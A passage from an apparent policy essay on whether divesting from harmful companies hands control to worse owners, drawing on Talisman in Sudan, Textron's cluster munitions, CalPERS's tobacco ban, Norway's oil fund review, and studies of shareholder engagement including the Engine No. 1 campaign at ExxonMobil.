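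| Mirova's summary of index exclusions | Unknown | Toxic releases rose by 28.7 percent relative to similar companies | Supports worse conduct, though the change of shareholders may not be the cause |

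## Case histories from Sudan, cluster munitions, tobacco and Norway's fund

In 2003, the Canadian company Talisman Energy sold its stake in a Sudanese oil project to an Indian state company, after several pension funds had sold their Talisman shares over Sudan's civil war. This is among the closest real examples of divestment handing control to less cautious owners. In three other well-known cases, no such buyer appears. Two arms manufacturers stopped making cluster munitions, so nobody took over production. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, sold tobacco shares to buyers it had no reason to identify. Norway's oil fund has sold its shares in dozens of companies in the same way, but in 2025 the country paused new ethical exclusions, partly because it feared the fund would have to sell its shares in some of the world's largest technology companies.

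Cases like these can show that an outcome is possible, and the order of events can sometimes rule out an explanation, but they can't show how common the outcome is. People remember these four because they were large or ended dramatically, while a fund that sold to a similar fund would not have made the news. We also can't observe what would have happened in Sudan if Talisman had stayed.

### Talisman and the war in Sudan

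Talisman went into Sudan in October 1998, during a civil war that killed about two million people. It took over Arakis, a smaller Canadian company that held a 25 percent share of the consortium developing oilfields in the war zone. State-owned companies held the rest: China National Petroleum Corporation had 40 percent, Malaysia's Petronas 30 percent and Sudan's own Sudapet 5 percent.

Oil helped pay for Sudan's war. *Oil and Politics* (Kobrin, 2004) reports that the country's oil revenue rose from $61 million in 1999 to almost $600 million in 2001, and that military spending rose steeply with it. The army bought helicopter gunships and drove civilians away from the oilfields. Talisman acknowledged that the military had used its airstrip for non-defensive purposes at least four times in 2000, against the company's stated position.

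The American Anti-Slavery Group led a campaign to persuade large investors to sell their Talisman shares. In 1999 and 2000, at least six American pension funds, including CalPERS and the funds for Texas teachers and New York City employees, sold millions of shares. The fund manager Fidelity also sold a large block but appears to have bought most of it back.

Before the Sudan deal, Talisman's shares traded about 20 percent above the value of its assets. While the company was in Sudan, they traded 10 to 20 percent below it, even though the project was producing more oil than expected. The price recovered almost as soon as Talisman announced it was leaving.

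A discount of that size could make leaving worthwhile for shareholders who cared only about money. According to Kobrin, Sudan never made up more than 12 percent of Talisman's operations. Suppose the whole company would have been worth $100 without the controversy, including $12 for Sudan. A 15 percent discount would reduce that to $85, so shareholders would have been better off giving the Sudanese business away and keeping the other $88. The same logic applies in Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner's model of reform. Talisman was able to sell the business rather than give it away, and ONGC Videsh, a subsidiary of India's national oil company, paid about $771 million for it.

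It is less clear that the campaign caused the discount. Talisman's shares fell 11 percent in the first few weeks after it announced the Arakis deal, before the campaign began. Investors were worried about the war and about the new shares Talisman was issuing to pay for the takeover. Kobrin also compared Talisman with four similar Canadian companies. Its ratio of value to cash flow fell from 12 percent above the average of the five in 1997 to 29 percent below it in 2000. But Canadian Natural Resources, which had no part in the Sudanese consortium, was valued even lower in 2000, at 3.2 times its cash flow against Talisman's 3.5. Kobrin accepts that no one can separate the campaign's effect from those of the war and American sanctions, but still concludes that campaigners forced Talisman out.

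*State rules* (Patey 2007) gives the US government most of the credit for Talisman's exit from Sudan. A bill in Congress threatened to shut oil companies working in Sudan out of American capital markets, and Talisman was listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Congress dropped that provision before it passed the Sudan Peace Act in October 2002, and Talisman announced the sale of its Sudanese stake later that month. Patey thinks the threat had already pushed Talisman to sell by then. Two European companies in Sudan, Lundin of Sweden and OMV of Austria, faced similar accusations of complicity in abuses, but no government threatened their access to capital, and they left on better terms.

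That comparison only partly supports Patey, because Lundin and OMV left in the same year as Talisman. Rebel attacks had interrupted their work, and buyers made attractive offers. The American threat may therefore explain the timing and price of Talisman's exit better than its decision to leave. Talisman also faced a $1 billion lawsuit, which a lawyer on the American Anti-Slavery Group's board had filed in New York in November 2001.

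This case involved two transfers. First, pension funds sold shares in Talisman to other investors. Even if those investors cared less about Sudan, they did not make Talisman stay in Sudan, and the company left two or three years later. Second, Talisman sold its assets there to a buyer it chose, and only this sale gave a new owner any control over the oilfields.

### Was the Indian owner worse?

ONGC Videsh was harder to embarrass. India imports much of its oil, and its government wanted fields abroad. When the first shipment from Sudan arrived in 2003, the deputy prime minister called it India's own oil, not imported oil. Patey describes the Chinese, Indian and Malaysian state companies as almost completely invulnerable to the pressure that had pushed out Western ones. In *Is Disengagement the Wisest Choice?* (2004), Bate and Schwab complained that Talisman had in effect abandoned the Sudanese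 to such companies. The other Western sellers made similar deals. Lundin sold its main Sudanese interest to Petronas, and OMV sold its interests to ONGC Videsh, according to Human Rights Watch's *Other Oil Companies*.

So the buyer faced less pressure than the seller. Whether it also restrained the Sudanese government less depends on how much Talisman had restrained it, which seems to be very little. In July 2000, Talisman endorsed recommendations from Amnesty International and agreed to raise the forced displacement of civilians with the government. The following May, according to Human Rights Watch, Amnesty said that the company had not kept its commitments. Glazebrook and Story (2012), in *The Community Obligations of Canadian Oil Companies*, blame Talisman's partners in particular, because without their support the company could not use the project's importance to the government as leverage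 to keep the army off its infrastructure. Talisman owned 25 percent of the project and three state companies owned the rest, so it was in a weak position to insist.

Talisman had some influence over how the project ran. It controlled the consortium's procurement department and supplied much of its technical knowledge. It also built clinics, schools and wells near the oilfields and hired accountants to check its compliance with a code of ethics. Its public reports are the source for the four misuses of the airstrip. Outsiders may well have learned less about the oilfields after Talisman left. A European stock listing did not guarantee openness, though. OMV commissioned an independent investigation of human rights in its area but told campaigners it would not publish the results.

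Neither Kobrin nor Patey compares the abuses around the oilfields before and after the sale, and a simple comparison would probably mislead. The government and the southern rebels were negotiating in 2002 and 2003, and by early 2004 the fighting in the south had eased greatly. If displacement fell under ONGC Videsh, the peace talks are a much more likely reason than the new shareholder. ONGC Videsh later said in its *ONGC response* that it had complied with all relevant laws and followed the UN Global Compact, a voluntary set of principles for business, but neither Kobrin nor Patey offers a measurement to check that account against.

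The campaigners ultimately wanted to change the Sudanese government's behaviour, and the companies' exits did little to achieve that. The oil kept flowing, and Patey concludes that the exits did not weaken the government. Human Rights Watch had nevertheless argued that the companies should not be in Sudan at all, because no outside pressure had a reasonable prospect of reducing the abuses. On that view, Talisman was wrong to stay even if its replacement behaved no better.

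Chevron's earlier departure did slow Sudan's oil development. The American company had discovered most of the oil, but it suspended work in 1984 after rebels killed three of its employees, and it later gave up its rights. The small companies that followed couldn't pay for a pipeline. Arakis needed at least $200 million for its share of a $1.4 billion project, and sanctions kept it out of the American bond market. Large-scale production began only in 1999, after Chinese, Malaysian and Canadian companies had brought money and expertise. When Talisman left in 2003, the wells were producing and the pipeline was full, so its buyer only had to pay for a share of a working business. A capable owner's exit seems to matter much more before the expensive part of a project is built.

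### Cluster munitions, where production stopped

A cluster bomb scatters many small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians months or years later. A 2008 treaty, the Convention on Cluster Munitions, bans them. Neither Singapore nor the United States has joined it, but Singapore Technologies Engineering gave up the cluster bomb business in 2015, and the American company Textron announced in August 2016 that it would do the same. Because the treaty did not bind either company's government, any effect it had was indirect, through customers, investors or public opinion.

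Textron is the better case for judging causes because it had to explain its decision to regulators. It sold its Sensor Fuzed Weapon mainly to foreign customers, and each sale needed approval from the US government and Congress. Inside Defense reports that the company gave reduced orders as its reason and said the political environment had made approvals hard to get.

The trouble with approvals came from the war in Yemen. American law allowed exports of cluster munitions only if no more than about 1 percent failed to explode and the buyer agreed not to use them where civilians were present. Human Rights Watch (2016) found that the Saudi-led coalition was repeatedly using cluster munitions in civilian areas, and that Textron's weapon had missed the reliability standard in several cases. On 27 May 2016, the US government suspended transfers of the weapon to Saudi Arabia. Three weeks later, a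 proposal to write the suspension into law failed narrowly in Congress, Human Rights Watch reported. Peace activists, drawn in by a local reporter's questions, had also protested at Textron's headquarters in Providence, Rhode Island.

Investor pressure had begun much earlier. The Dutch peace group PAX started its Stop Explosive Investments campaign in 2009 and regularly published lists of the banks and funds that financed cluster munition producers. According to the campaign's *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production*, 88 financial institutions had adopted policies against such investments by 2017, and ten countries had banned them by law. The campaign's *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions* quotes a financial analyst who said that many European investors had excluded Textron because of its position on weapons treaties.

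But the dates fit the export block much better. Textron kept making the weapon through seven years of the investor campaign and gave it up about three months after the government stopped the Saudi deliveries. PAX counted 49 financial institutions with about $12.4 billion in the company that year, according to Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions*. This shows that Textron was in no danger of running out of finance, though not how much money went into bombs, because the total covers the whole company, which also makes Cessna aircraft and Bell helicopters.

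Investors may have helped a little. Once orders had dried up, closing the production line cost Textron little, and the prospect of getting European shareholders back was a small extra reason to do it. Textron couldn't expect all of them back, though, because it also made key components for nuclear weapons, which many of the same investors refuse to finance. Another American company, Orbital ATK, stopped making a component for the weapon at around the same time, but this isn't independent evidence that investor pressure worked, because Textron was the customer.

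Textron made its last delivery in 2017, and no other company bought the production line. Any American buyer would have faced the same export rules and had few customers. In Sudan, by contrast, the oil had a ready market and the government was eager to sell it. A harmful business is likely to find a new owner if it still makes money, whatever the old owner's reasons for leaving. Governments can remove that profit more easily than shareholders can, as the US government did in Textron's case by restricting exports.

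### CalPERS and tobacco

CalPERS decided to drop tobacco in 2000 and has barred its own managers from holding shares in cigarette companies since 2001. At first, it let outside managers keep the tobacco shares they already held. Accounts of its reasons differ. Axios' *Anti-tobacco policy has cost California pensioners bigly* describes the decision as a public-health measure, while R Street Institute's *CalPERS considers* says the fund presented it as a financial one, at a time when tobacco companies were facing lawsuits.

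As a financial decision, it went badly. In 2016, the consulting firm Wilshire estimated what CalPERS had lost by not owning the shares. Foresti (2016), in *Tobacco Divestment Analysis*, set out the yearly figures. The policy cost money in 14 of the 16 years covered, with a worst loss of $423 million in 2011 and a best gain of $183 million in 2013. The losses came to $2.39 billion in all. Wilshire also counted what that money would have earned if it had stayed in the fund:

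total cost = previous total × (1 + the fund's return) + new loss

At the end of 2015, for example, the total stood at $3,264 million. In the first half of 2016, the fund earned 3.68 percent and missed out on another $290 million from tobacco. The new total was therefore 3,264 × 1.0368 + 290, or about $3,674 million. Wilshire's figure, which includes small trading costs, was $3.68 billion, or 1.2 percent of the fund's value.

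Wilshire calculated that excluding 22 tobacco companies would make the return on CalPERS's shares differ from the market's by at least $330 million about one year in five, with a gain as likely as a loss. It did not predict that the losses would continue. Yet if each year had been a coin toss, the chance of 14 or more losing years out of 16 would have been only about 1 in 480. Tobacco companies were probably better businesses than investors expected in 2000. But as Blitz and Fabozzi argue, CalPERS might have earned much the same return from other companies that were equally profitable and cautious about expanding.

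The board kept the policy even after seeing how much it had cost. In December 2016, its investment committee voted 9 to 3 to keep the ban, against the advice of staff, who had wanted to end it. Associated Press' *CalPERS Votes To Sell All Tobacco Stocks* (2016) reports that the committee also extended the ban to outside managers, who held the last $550 million of tobacco investments. Most committee members thought that tougher regulation and falling smoking rates made the industry a risky investment. The board must review each divestment at least every five years. Gellhaus, who prepared Wilshire's later analysis, says it last affirmed its policies in March 2021.

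CalPERS's staff have a more general objection, close to the claim about control. In a leaflet, CalPERS says that divesting removes its "seat at the table" as a large shareholder. CalMatters (2026) reports that the staff were still opposing divestment bills in May 2026, as campaigners called on the fund to sell its holdings in Palantir, a data-analysis company, and two private prison operators.

CalPERS probably gave up little useful influence by selling its tobacco shares. A shareholder might persuade a cigarette company to market less aggressively to teenagers, but not to stop selling cigarettes, which are nearly all of its business. The buyers of CalPERS's shares are unknown. If they resembled other tobacco shareholders, many were asset managers and index funds, and they had no reason to push the companies to sell more cigarettes than the companies' own executives already wanted to sell.

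There is no sign that the sale changed the industry either. Tobacco companies were buying back shares rather than issuing new ones, so they didn't need CalPERS's money. Smoking rates did fall, but taxes, smoking bans and health campaigns are much more obvious causes. CalPERS may have encouraged other funds to sell, or made it slightly easier for politicians to attack the industry, but $3.68 billion is a lot to lose for effects that nobody has measured.

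CalPERS's other exclusions had mixed results. According to Axios, the fund lost $4.94 billion by avoiding companies in South Africa and $7 million by avoiding gunmakers, but gained $293 million by avoiding companies linked to Iran and Sudan. Citing only the tobacco figure or only the Iran and Sudan gain would therefore give a misleading picture of what divestment costs.

### How Norway's oil fund excludes a company

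Norway saves its oil revenue in the Government Pension Fund Global, the world's largest sovereign wealth fund. It was worth $2.2 trillion in February 2026, according to Reuters' *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad* (2026), and it owns shares in more than 7,000 companies. A unit of Norges Bank, the central bank, manages it under ethical rules that parliament has approved.

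Under the system in place until 2025, an independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and advised the bank, which made the final decision. It had three main choices:

- Exclusion: the fund sells its shares and buys no more.
- Observation: the fund keeps its shares while the council watches whether the company improves.
- Active ownership: the fund keeps its shares and engages with the company.

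Norway's fund excludes some companies because of what they make. It has excluded tobacco producers since 2010, and it bars makers of nuclear weapons, cluster munitions and landmines. Since 2016, it has also been able to exclude mining and power companies that get at least 30 percent of their revenue from coal used for energy, or base at least 30 percent of their operations on it. It excludes other companies for their conduct, such as serious human rights abuses or severe environmental damage.

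The bank normally sells before it announces an exclusion, so that the news doesn't lower the price it gets. It sells on the open market, so it can't choose the buyers. The fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. It is a significant shareholder in many large companies but controls almost none, so selling rarely means giving up control.

The rules let an excluded mining company return to the fund if its coal business falls below the threshold, whereas a tobacco company would have to give up tobacco. The coal rule resembles the tilting that Edmans and colleagues modelled. Its weakness is that a mining company can get below the threshold by selling a coal mine instead of closing it.

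Textron's case shows how long investors have to maintain such a policy. Norway excluded the company at the start of 2009 for making cluster munitions, and it did not stop making them until more than seven years later.

### The 2025 pause

Excluding tobacco companies and companies tied to Sudan cost investors little compared with excluding the largest technology companies. In 2025, Norway's fund sold some of its Israeli holdings after criticism over the war in Gaza. It also excluded the American manufacturer Caterpillar, whose bulldozers Israeli forces used in the Palestinian territories. The same reasoning could have led it to exclude Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet for their work for the Israeli government. In November 2025, Norway's parliament paused new ethical exclusions while a commission reviewed the rules.

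The concern was partly financial. Wilshire calculated for CalPERS that excluding 22 tobacco companies, which made up only 1.45 percent of the market index, could shift returns by hundreds of millions of dollars. A few technology companies make up a far larger part of the world's stock markets, so a fund without them would no longer track those markets closely. The concern was also political. Ida Wolden Bache, the governor of Norges Bank, said in February 2026 that the fund faced conflicting expectations at home and abroad.

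The pause ruled out the kind of sale that the argument about less cautious owners warns against. Norway kept its shares and votes, and no one else could buy them. But the fund could no longer threaten to sell, and a company has less reason to take a shareholder's complaint seriously if the shareholder can't sell.

### The commission's report and its critics

The commission, led by the former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, delivered its report, NOU 2026: 11, on 15 October 2026. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) summarises the commission's main proposals. NHH is a Norwegian business school, and one of its professors sat on the commission. Under these proposals, Norges Bank would normally try active ownership first and exclude a company only if that failed. The Council on Ethics would still assess companies but no longer recommend what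 to do about them. The bank would continue to publish the names of excluded companies and the reasons.

The commission also wants to let the fund buy shares in nuclear weapons makers based in countries that are allied with Norway and recognised as nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In practice, this means the United States, Britain and France. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister and a former head of NATO, called it a paradox that Norway relies on NATO's nuclear weapons but can't invest in the companies that make them.

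Those companies would return to the fund without changing anything. If investors come back because their own government changes its mind, a company has less reason to pay for reforms rather than wait. A consistent defence policy may be worth that drawback, but readmitting the companies would also make the fund's other exclusions look less permanent.

For technology companies, the most important proposal concerns size. Roger Schjerva, a critic at the consultancy Rud Pedersen, discusses it in a Norwegian engineering magazine article, *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* (2026). By his account of the report, Norges Bank would have to consider whether the fund would remain broad, global and diversified after an exclusion. The commission set no limit on how large a company must be before this matters. Schjerva calls the result "too big to exclude" and names Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia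 and Tesla as likely beneficiaries. All six are important in artificial intelligence, and several develop it or supply its developers.

Schjerva's second complaint is that the bank would also weigh how a company's home country might retaliate. The commission uses the American reaction to the Caterpillar exclusion as an example. A government might then protect its companies just by credibly threatening tariffs or restrictions on the fund's access to its markets, but companies from small countries would have no such protection.

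Schjerva doesn't say that the report exempts technology companies by name. The two rules, as he describes them, would apply to any company that was large enough or had a powerful enough government behind it. They also wouldn't stop the fund from voting its shares. Whether they would protect the technology companies in practice would depend on how Norges Bank used its discretion.

Amnesty International's *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain* makes a similar objection and calls the proposals the worst setback for the fund's human rights safeguards in two decades. It says some companies could stay in the fund despite serious risks, even after talks had failed, and that some of the council's assessments could become confidential. Amnesty adds that other investors and companies watch what the fund does. If so, weaker rules would do harm well beyond Norway's 1.5 percent.

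The commission's defenders can reply that selling Microsoft shares would not make the company behave better, while a shareholder of this size can at least get a meeting. That is reasonable if the meetings achieve something. Schjerva doubts that the public could tell whether they do, because the fear of retaliation that discourages exclusion might also lead the bank to criticize American companies in private.

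The proposals are not yet policy. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, promised a public consultation before the government makes its own proposal. His minority Labour government needs the Greens and the Socialist Left to pass its budget, and leading politicians in both parties attacked the report on the day it came out.

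## Studies of investors who stayed and pressed for change

An investor who sells gives up influence only if staying would have changed something. Some investors with tiny holdings seem to have changed what companies did, but many funds that promise to influence companies have no measurable effect.

### What a shareholder can do

The cheapest way for an investor to press for change is to write to, call or meet a company's managers privately. Managers can refuse, and the public may never hear about the request. A shareholder proposal puts a request to a vote at the annual meeting. Most proposals at American companies are not binding, so managers can ignore even one that passes, though they often respond to it.

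Shareholders can also vote against directors. Most directors run unopposed, so they usually keep their seats, but a low vote is embarrassing. Critics of ExxonMobil cited by Net Zero Investor say an unopposed director at a large American company rarely gets less than 90 percent of the vote. Saint-Jean (2025) found in *Exit or Voice?* that pressure from American mutual funds was generally effective, particularly when directors were up for re-election.

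The most expensive tool is a proxy fight, in which investors nominate rival candidates for the board and campaign for them. It is also the only tool that can transfer some control of the company.

Finally, an investor can threaten to sell. The threat works only if managers care about the share price and the investor's sale could lower it. An investor who has already sold everything can no longer make this threat.

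### Private talks with 613 companies

The best evidence on private talks comes from one large asset manager's files. Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2015), in *Active Ownership*, studied the manager's attempts to change American companies between 1999 and 2009. They grouped all contacts with a company about the same issue into one sequence. In a summary of the paper, Karakaş (2015) counts 2,152 sequences at 613 companies. Of these sequences, 18 percent succeeded, taking about a year and a half on average.

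Requests about how the company was governed succeeded 24 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for environmental and social requests. Environmental and social requests also took more contacts, an average of 3.7 each compared with 2.2 for governance requests. On those figures, the manager made roughly 28 contacts for each environmental or social success and nine for each governance success.

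A sequence counted as a success if the manager's database recorded a "milestone", meaning that the company had made an improvement the manager wanted, so the manager was judging its own results. In a 2012 draft, Dimson and colleagues say that milestones were recorded using objective criteria and that nobody seems to have added entries after seeing how the share price moved. But some requests were only for better disclosure or a sustainability report, which a company can provide without changing anything else.

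It is also hard to know how many of these companies would have acted anyway. In one of the draft's examples, the manager contacted a technology company three times about the environment before the company adopted a plan to take back and recycle its products. Greenpeace had already publicly demanded that the company become greener. Nearly half of the sequences came shortly after news coverage of the company involved, though the coverage was not always on the same subject.

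In the year after investors first contacted them, the companies' shares returned 2.3 percent more than shares in similar-sized companies. The difference was 7.1 percent where the request succeeded, and there was no detectable effect where it failed. This suggests that the changes didn't cost shareholders money on average. It doesn't prove that the changes raised profits, since well-run companies may be both more willing to agree and more likely to do well.

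The manager owned only about 0.1 percent of a typical target, and in the draft the size of its holding did not predict whether its requests succeeded. They succeeded more often at companies with a reputation to protect and money to spend, and when other investors or campaigners joined in. The manager was among the hundred largest in the world and contacted more than 3,000 companies, so its name probably got it access that a small investor with the same 0.1 percent would not have. If such a manager sells, the company loses a critic it listens to, and few of the buyers could replace it, even though the shares carry very few votes.

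### Pension funds and power plants

In *Influence without Activism*, Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026) tested whether plants' greenhouse gas emissions fell after environmentally minded pension funds came to own more of the parent company. They measured pollution directly instead of relying on milestones in a database, using the emissions that 5,241 American plants owned by 685 listed companies reported to the EPA from 2010 to 2021.

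They classified public pension funds by politics, on the grounds that Democrats care more about carbon emissions than Republicans. If a fund owned 1 percent of a company and 60 percent of the fund's trustees were Democrats, it added 0.6 percentage points to the company's green ownership. A second version used the party of the state's governor instead.

Green funds may choose companies that are about to cut emissions anyway, so Kahn and colleagues looked for changes in ownership that had nothing to do with the companies. Some came from state elections, which change who runs a fund. Others came from funds buying and selling shares to keep to a fixed mix of investments. Suppose a fund has $50 billion in shares and $50 billion in other assets, and wants half its money in each. If the other assets rise by 10 percent, the fund is worth $105 billion and needs $52.5 billion in shares, so it buys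 another $2.5 billion across the hundreds or thousands of companies it holds. The researchers used the returns on other assets to predict how much of each company a fund would own.

One extra percentage point of green ownership was followed by emissions about 3 percent lower over four years. That is a large change in ownership, since green funds held only about 0.9 percent of the average company. The result held when the researchers accounted for the politics of each plant's state and for ownership by other institutions.

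As a rough calculation, suppose a green fund sells 0.2 percent of a company to buyers with no particular view about carbon. If the relationship also works in reverse, the company's emissions would be about 0.6 percent higher four years later. For the average company in the data, which emitted 4.39 million tonnes a year, that would be about 26,000 more tonnes a year. This is the best evidence that a small shareholder's exit can make a company behave worse.

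A green owner's departure can do harm even if the buyer isn't reckless. Simple comparisons linked greater ownership by Republican-run funds to higher emissions, but the link disappeared when Kahn and colleagues used predicted ownership instead. In this more careful test, companies lost a green owner's influence on emissions when it sold, but Republican-run funds had no detectable harmful effect.

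How the green funds had this effect is less clear. Companies with more green ownership did not receive more environmental proposals, and the proposals they received were no more likely to pass. Green funds' votes were inconsistent. Funds with mostly Democratic trustees were 13 percentage points less likely than other public pension funds to support an environmental proposal, while funds in states with Democratic governors were 9 points more likely to support one. An earlier version of the paper, *Divestment and Engagement* (2023), attributed the effect to active engagement. The 2026 version suggests that managers try to follow their shareholders' wishes even when nobody campaigns for change.

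The effect came almost entirely from the three largest funds: CalPERS, CalSTRS (which serves California's teachers) and New York State's main fund. One more percentage point of ownership by these three was associated with a fall of 5.9 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for all the other green funds, which was indistinguishable from zero. Kahn and colleagues warn that large and small funds tend to own the same companies, so their effects are hard to separate. Still, the three large funds also talk to managers and other shareholders most visibly, so private talks remain a plausible explanation.

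Companies did not respond by selling their dirty plants or filing more green patents. In a brief on the earlier version, Kahn and colleagues say the companies mainly cut the power they produced at their dirtiest facilities. Across all power plants in the data whose emissions fell, electricity output fell by almost exactly the same percentage as emissions. This comparison includes plants regardless of how green their owners were, so it shows how plants usually cut emissions rather than how green shareholders influenced them.

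When a plant cuts its output, its customers still want electricity. If another company's coal plant supplied it, total emissions fell by less than the study implies. Kahn and colleagues did not measure whether this happened. The same problem affects the studies of banks that stopped lending to coal.

### Funds that choose better companies without changing them

Socially responsible mutual funds seem much less influential. Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2023), in *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?*, assessed these funds' effects on companies using 18 measures of conduct, including toxic releases, workplace injuries, board composition and employees' reviews of their employers. All the funds said they picked responsible companies, and 81 percent also said they pressed companies to improve.

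The funds kept the first promise, since the companies they held polluted less, had fewer serious injuries and had more women on their boards. But the funds did not favour companies that had recently improved.

To test whether the funds changed anything, Heath and colleagues used the star ratings that the research company Morningstar gives to mutual funds. A fund just above a cut-off gets one more star than an almost identical fund just below it, and investors put more money into funds with more stars. The researchers matched socially responsible funds with ordinary funds of similar size and past returns that had one star fewer. The higher-rated funds ended up with about 23 percent more money, which they invested in the companies they already favored.

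None of the 18 measures changed significantly at those companies, even after three years. The result was the same whether or not the fund said it pressed companies to improve. The extra money didn't lead to more environmental or social proposals either.

However, the test involved very small changes in ownership. Socially responsible funds owned 0.27 percent of the average company, and if they had all grown by 23 percent, that would have risen to about 0.33 percent. At the rate Kahn and colleagues found for pension funds, another 0.06 percentage points would cut emissions by only about 0.2 percent, which would be hard to detect. But Heath and colleagues calculated that their method could reliably detect a meaningful change. They also compared companies across the whole sample, where the funds' ownership ranged from zero to more than 8 percent, and found that higher ownership was not associated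 with any later improvement.

The two kinds of fund also have different reasons to act. A mutual fund competes for customers, who can see which companies it owns but can't easily tell whether it persuaded any of them to change. Talking to companies costs money, and competitors that own the same shares benefit for free. Heath and colleagues cite research by Michaely, Ordonez-Calafi and Rubio in which socially responsible funds supported environmental and social proposals that were unlikely to pass, but voted against them when their own votes could decide the result. If a fund like that sells to an indifferent investor, the company faces only slightly less pressure to be cautious.

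### Three seats on ExxonMobil's board

In May 2021, a new hedge fund called Engine No. 1 defeated the management of ExxonMobil, America's largest oil company, in a shareholder vote that gave the fund's candidates three of the 12 board seats. The fund owned 0.02 percent of the company, according to the law firm Skadden's *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (2021).

Engine No. 1 argued that Exxon was a badly run business as well as a polluter. Van Wert (2021) recounts in *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* that the company had lost half its market value in a decade while its net debt grew from $8 billion to $63 billion. The fund said Exxon was investing in oil that would make money only above $87 a barrel, while its competitors needed $47 to $60. None of Exxon's independent directors had worked in the oil and gas industry. The company planned to spend $3 billion on alternative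 energy over five years, or 2.4 percent of its investment budget.

This case was aimed at investors who rarely supported environmental campaigns. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest managers of index funds, controlled about 21 percent of the shares. Holders of only 72 percent of the shares voted, so the three had nearly 30 percent of the votes. From 2015 to 2019, BlackRock and Vanguard had supported fewer than 5 percent of proposals on environmental, social and governance issues. The campaign's leader, Charlie Penner, held more than a hundred meetings with institutional shareholders. CalSTRS backed the campaign from its first day, and two influential firms that advise shareholders on voting each recommended some of its candidates.

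Exxon appointed three new directors of its own before the vote, which won over one well-known hedge fund but not enough of the others.

The final count, which ExxonMobil (2021) filed with regulators, shows how little the fund's own shares mattered. The 12 candidates with the most votes won seats:

| Candidate | Nominated by | Votes (millions) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaisa Hietala | Engine No. 1 | 1,511 | Elected |
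| Gregory Goff | Engine No. 1 | 1,426 | Elected |
| Alexander Karsner | Engine No. 1 | 1,218 | Elected |
| Steven Kandarian | Exxon | 1,173 | Elected |
| Douglas Oberhelman | Exxon | 1,145 | Not elected |
| Anders Runevad | Engine No. 1 | 295 | Not elected |

The table leaves out eight Exxon candidates who won easily and two others who lost. Karsner finished about 73 million votes ahead of Oberhelman, the losing candidate with the most votes. Engine No. 1 owned fewer than a million shares. Bloomberg's *Exxon CEO Is Dealt Stinging Setback at Hands of New Activist* reports that BlackRock owned 6.6 percent of Exxon, or about 280 million shares. BlackRock voted for Karsner, who would have lost without its votes.

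Runevad's result suggests that the more committed investors would not have got far alone. CalPERS, CalSTRS and New York State's fund voted for all four of Engine No. 1's candidates, but none of the three big index managers or the two advisory firms supported Runevad, and he got less than a quarter as many votes as Karsner.

CalSTRS owned a little over $300 million of Exxon shares, probably less than 0.2 percent of the company. If it had divested the year before, the loss of its votes would not have changed the outcome. But Engine No. 1 would have lost an early and prominent supporter, which may have mattered more. If everyone who voted for Runevad had sold to investors who followed management's advice, Karsner would almost certainly have lost his seat. Divestment by many investors can therefore affect control very differently from divestment by one fund.

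### What Exxon did with its new directors

Later in 2021, Exxon announced plans to cut its greenhouse gas intensity by 20 to 30 percent from its 2016 level by 2030. Intensity means emissions per unit of output, so if it falls by 25 percent while output rises by a third, total emissions don't change. The target also excludes the far larger emissions from customers burning the fuel.

The price of oil then rose sharply, and Exxon pumped more of it. In May 2024, it completed its $60 billion purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources, which more than doubled its production in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico. *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the three new directors "rolled over". A spokesman for Engine No. 1 said the world needed oil and gas in the short term. In January 2024, Exxon had sued climate-minded shareholders to keep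 their proposal off the ballot, and it continued the case after they withdrew the proposal. Shareholders re-elected the board that spring.

By December 2025, ExxonMobil (2025) planned to produce the equivalent of 5.5 million barrels of oil a day by 2030 and to double its 2024 output in the Permian. It expected to meet all its intensity targets four years early and planned about $20 billion of lower-emission investment from 2025 to 2030. Semafor's *Exxon plans to cut low-carbon spending by a third* (2025) reports that the company had earlier planned $30 billion, and that its chief executive blamed the cut on weak demand and less supportive government policies.

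Even the reduced plan is several times the $3 billion that Exxon had budgeted before the campaign, though the categories may not match exactly. The new directors may have contributed to the increase, but so may the subsidies and customers that seemed to be coming in 2021. There is no sign that the new directors, who held three of the 12 seats, limited how much oil Exxon produced, which was the central question. Most of the shareholders who elected them wanted better returns, and producing more oil was a way to get those returns when oil became more profitable.

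### Selling in public as a form of voice

Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo (2023) argue in *Voice Through Divestment* that selling shares publicly is a way of speaking up, though economists usually treat the two as alternatives. In their view, a public sale is more convincing than a letter because the investor backs the message with action. They study divestment pledges that spread on social media, including Ireland's decision to sell its fund's fossil-fuel shares.

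Becht and colleagues found that widely shared divestment pledges lowered the share prices of all high-carbon companies, even those whose shares nobody had pledged to sell. They think a pledge moves prices when it supports a story that changes how risky investors think the industry is. Online attention to the divestment campaign peaked as investors began to demand higher returns from high-carbon companies, and before many companies and investors made net-zero commitments.

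Becht (2025) called the choice between exit and voice a false dichotomy, because divestment can make engagement more effective. A manager may take a worried shareholder more seriously after watching other shareholders leave. If so, some investors who sell could be helping those who stay, although the sellers give up their own votes.

But the order of events is weak evidence that the pledges caused the commitments. The Paris climate agreement and new climate policies came in the same years and could have caused both. Ormazabal (2025), discussing the work at a conference, said it filled a gap in the evidence on stigma, but asked how large the effect on emissions was compared with ordinary selling or voting, and whether it would last if the political mood changed. A quiet sale through a broker has none of these effects because nobody hears about it.

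### When keeping the shares is worth something

As in the voting model, a vote matters most when the result is close. At Exxon's 2021 meeting, a proposal asking only for a report on how climate policy might affect the company got 49.4 percent of the vote. It would have passed if holders of about 0.4 percent of the company's shares had switched sides. Where a founder has a majority of the votes, other shareholders can't pass a proposal without the founder's support, which also limits shareholder proposals on AI.

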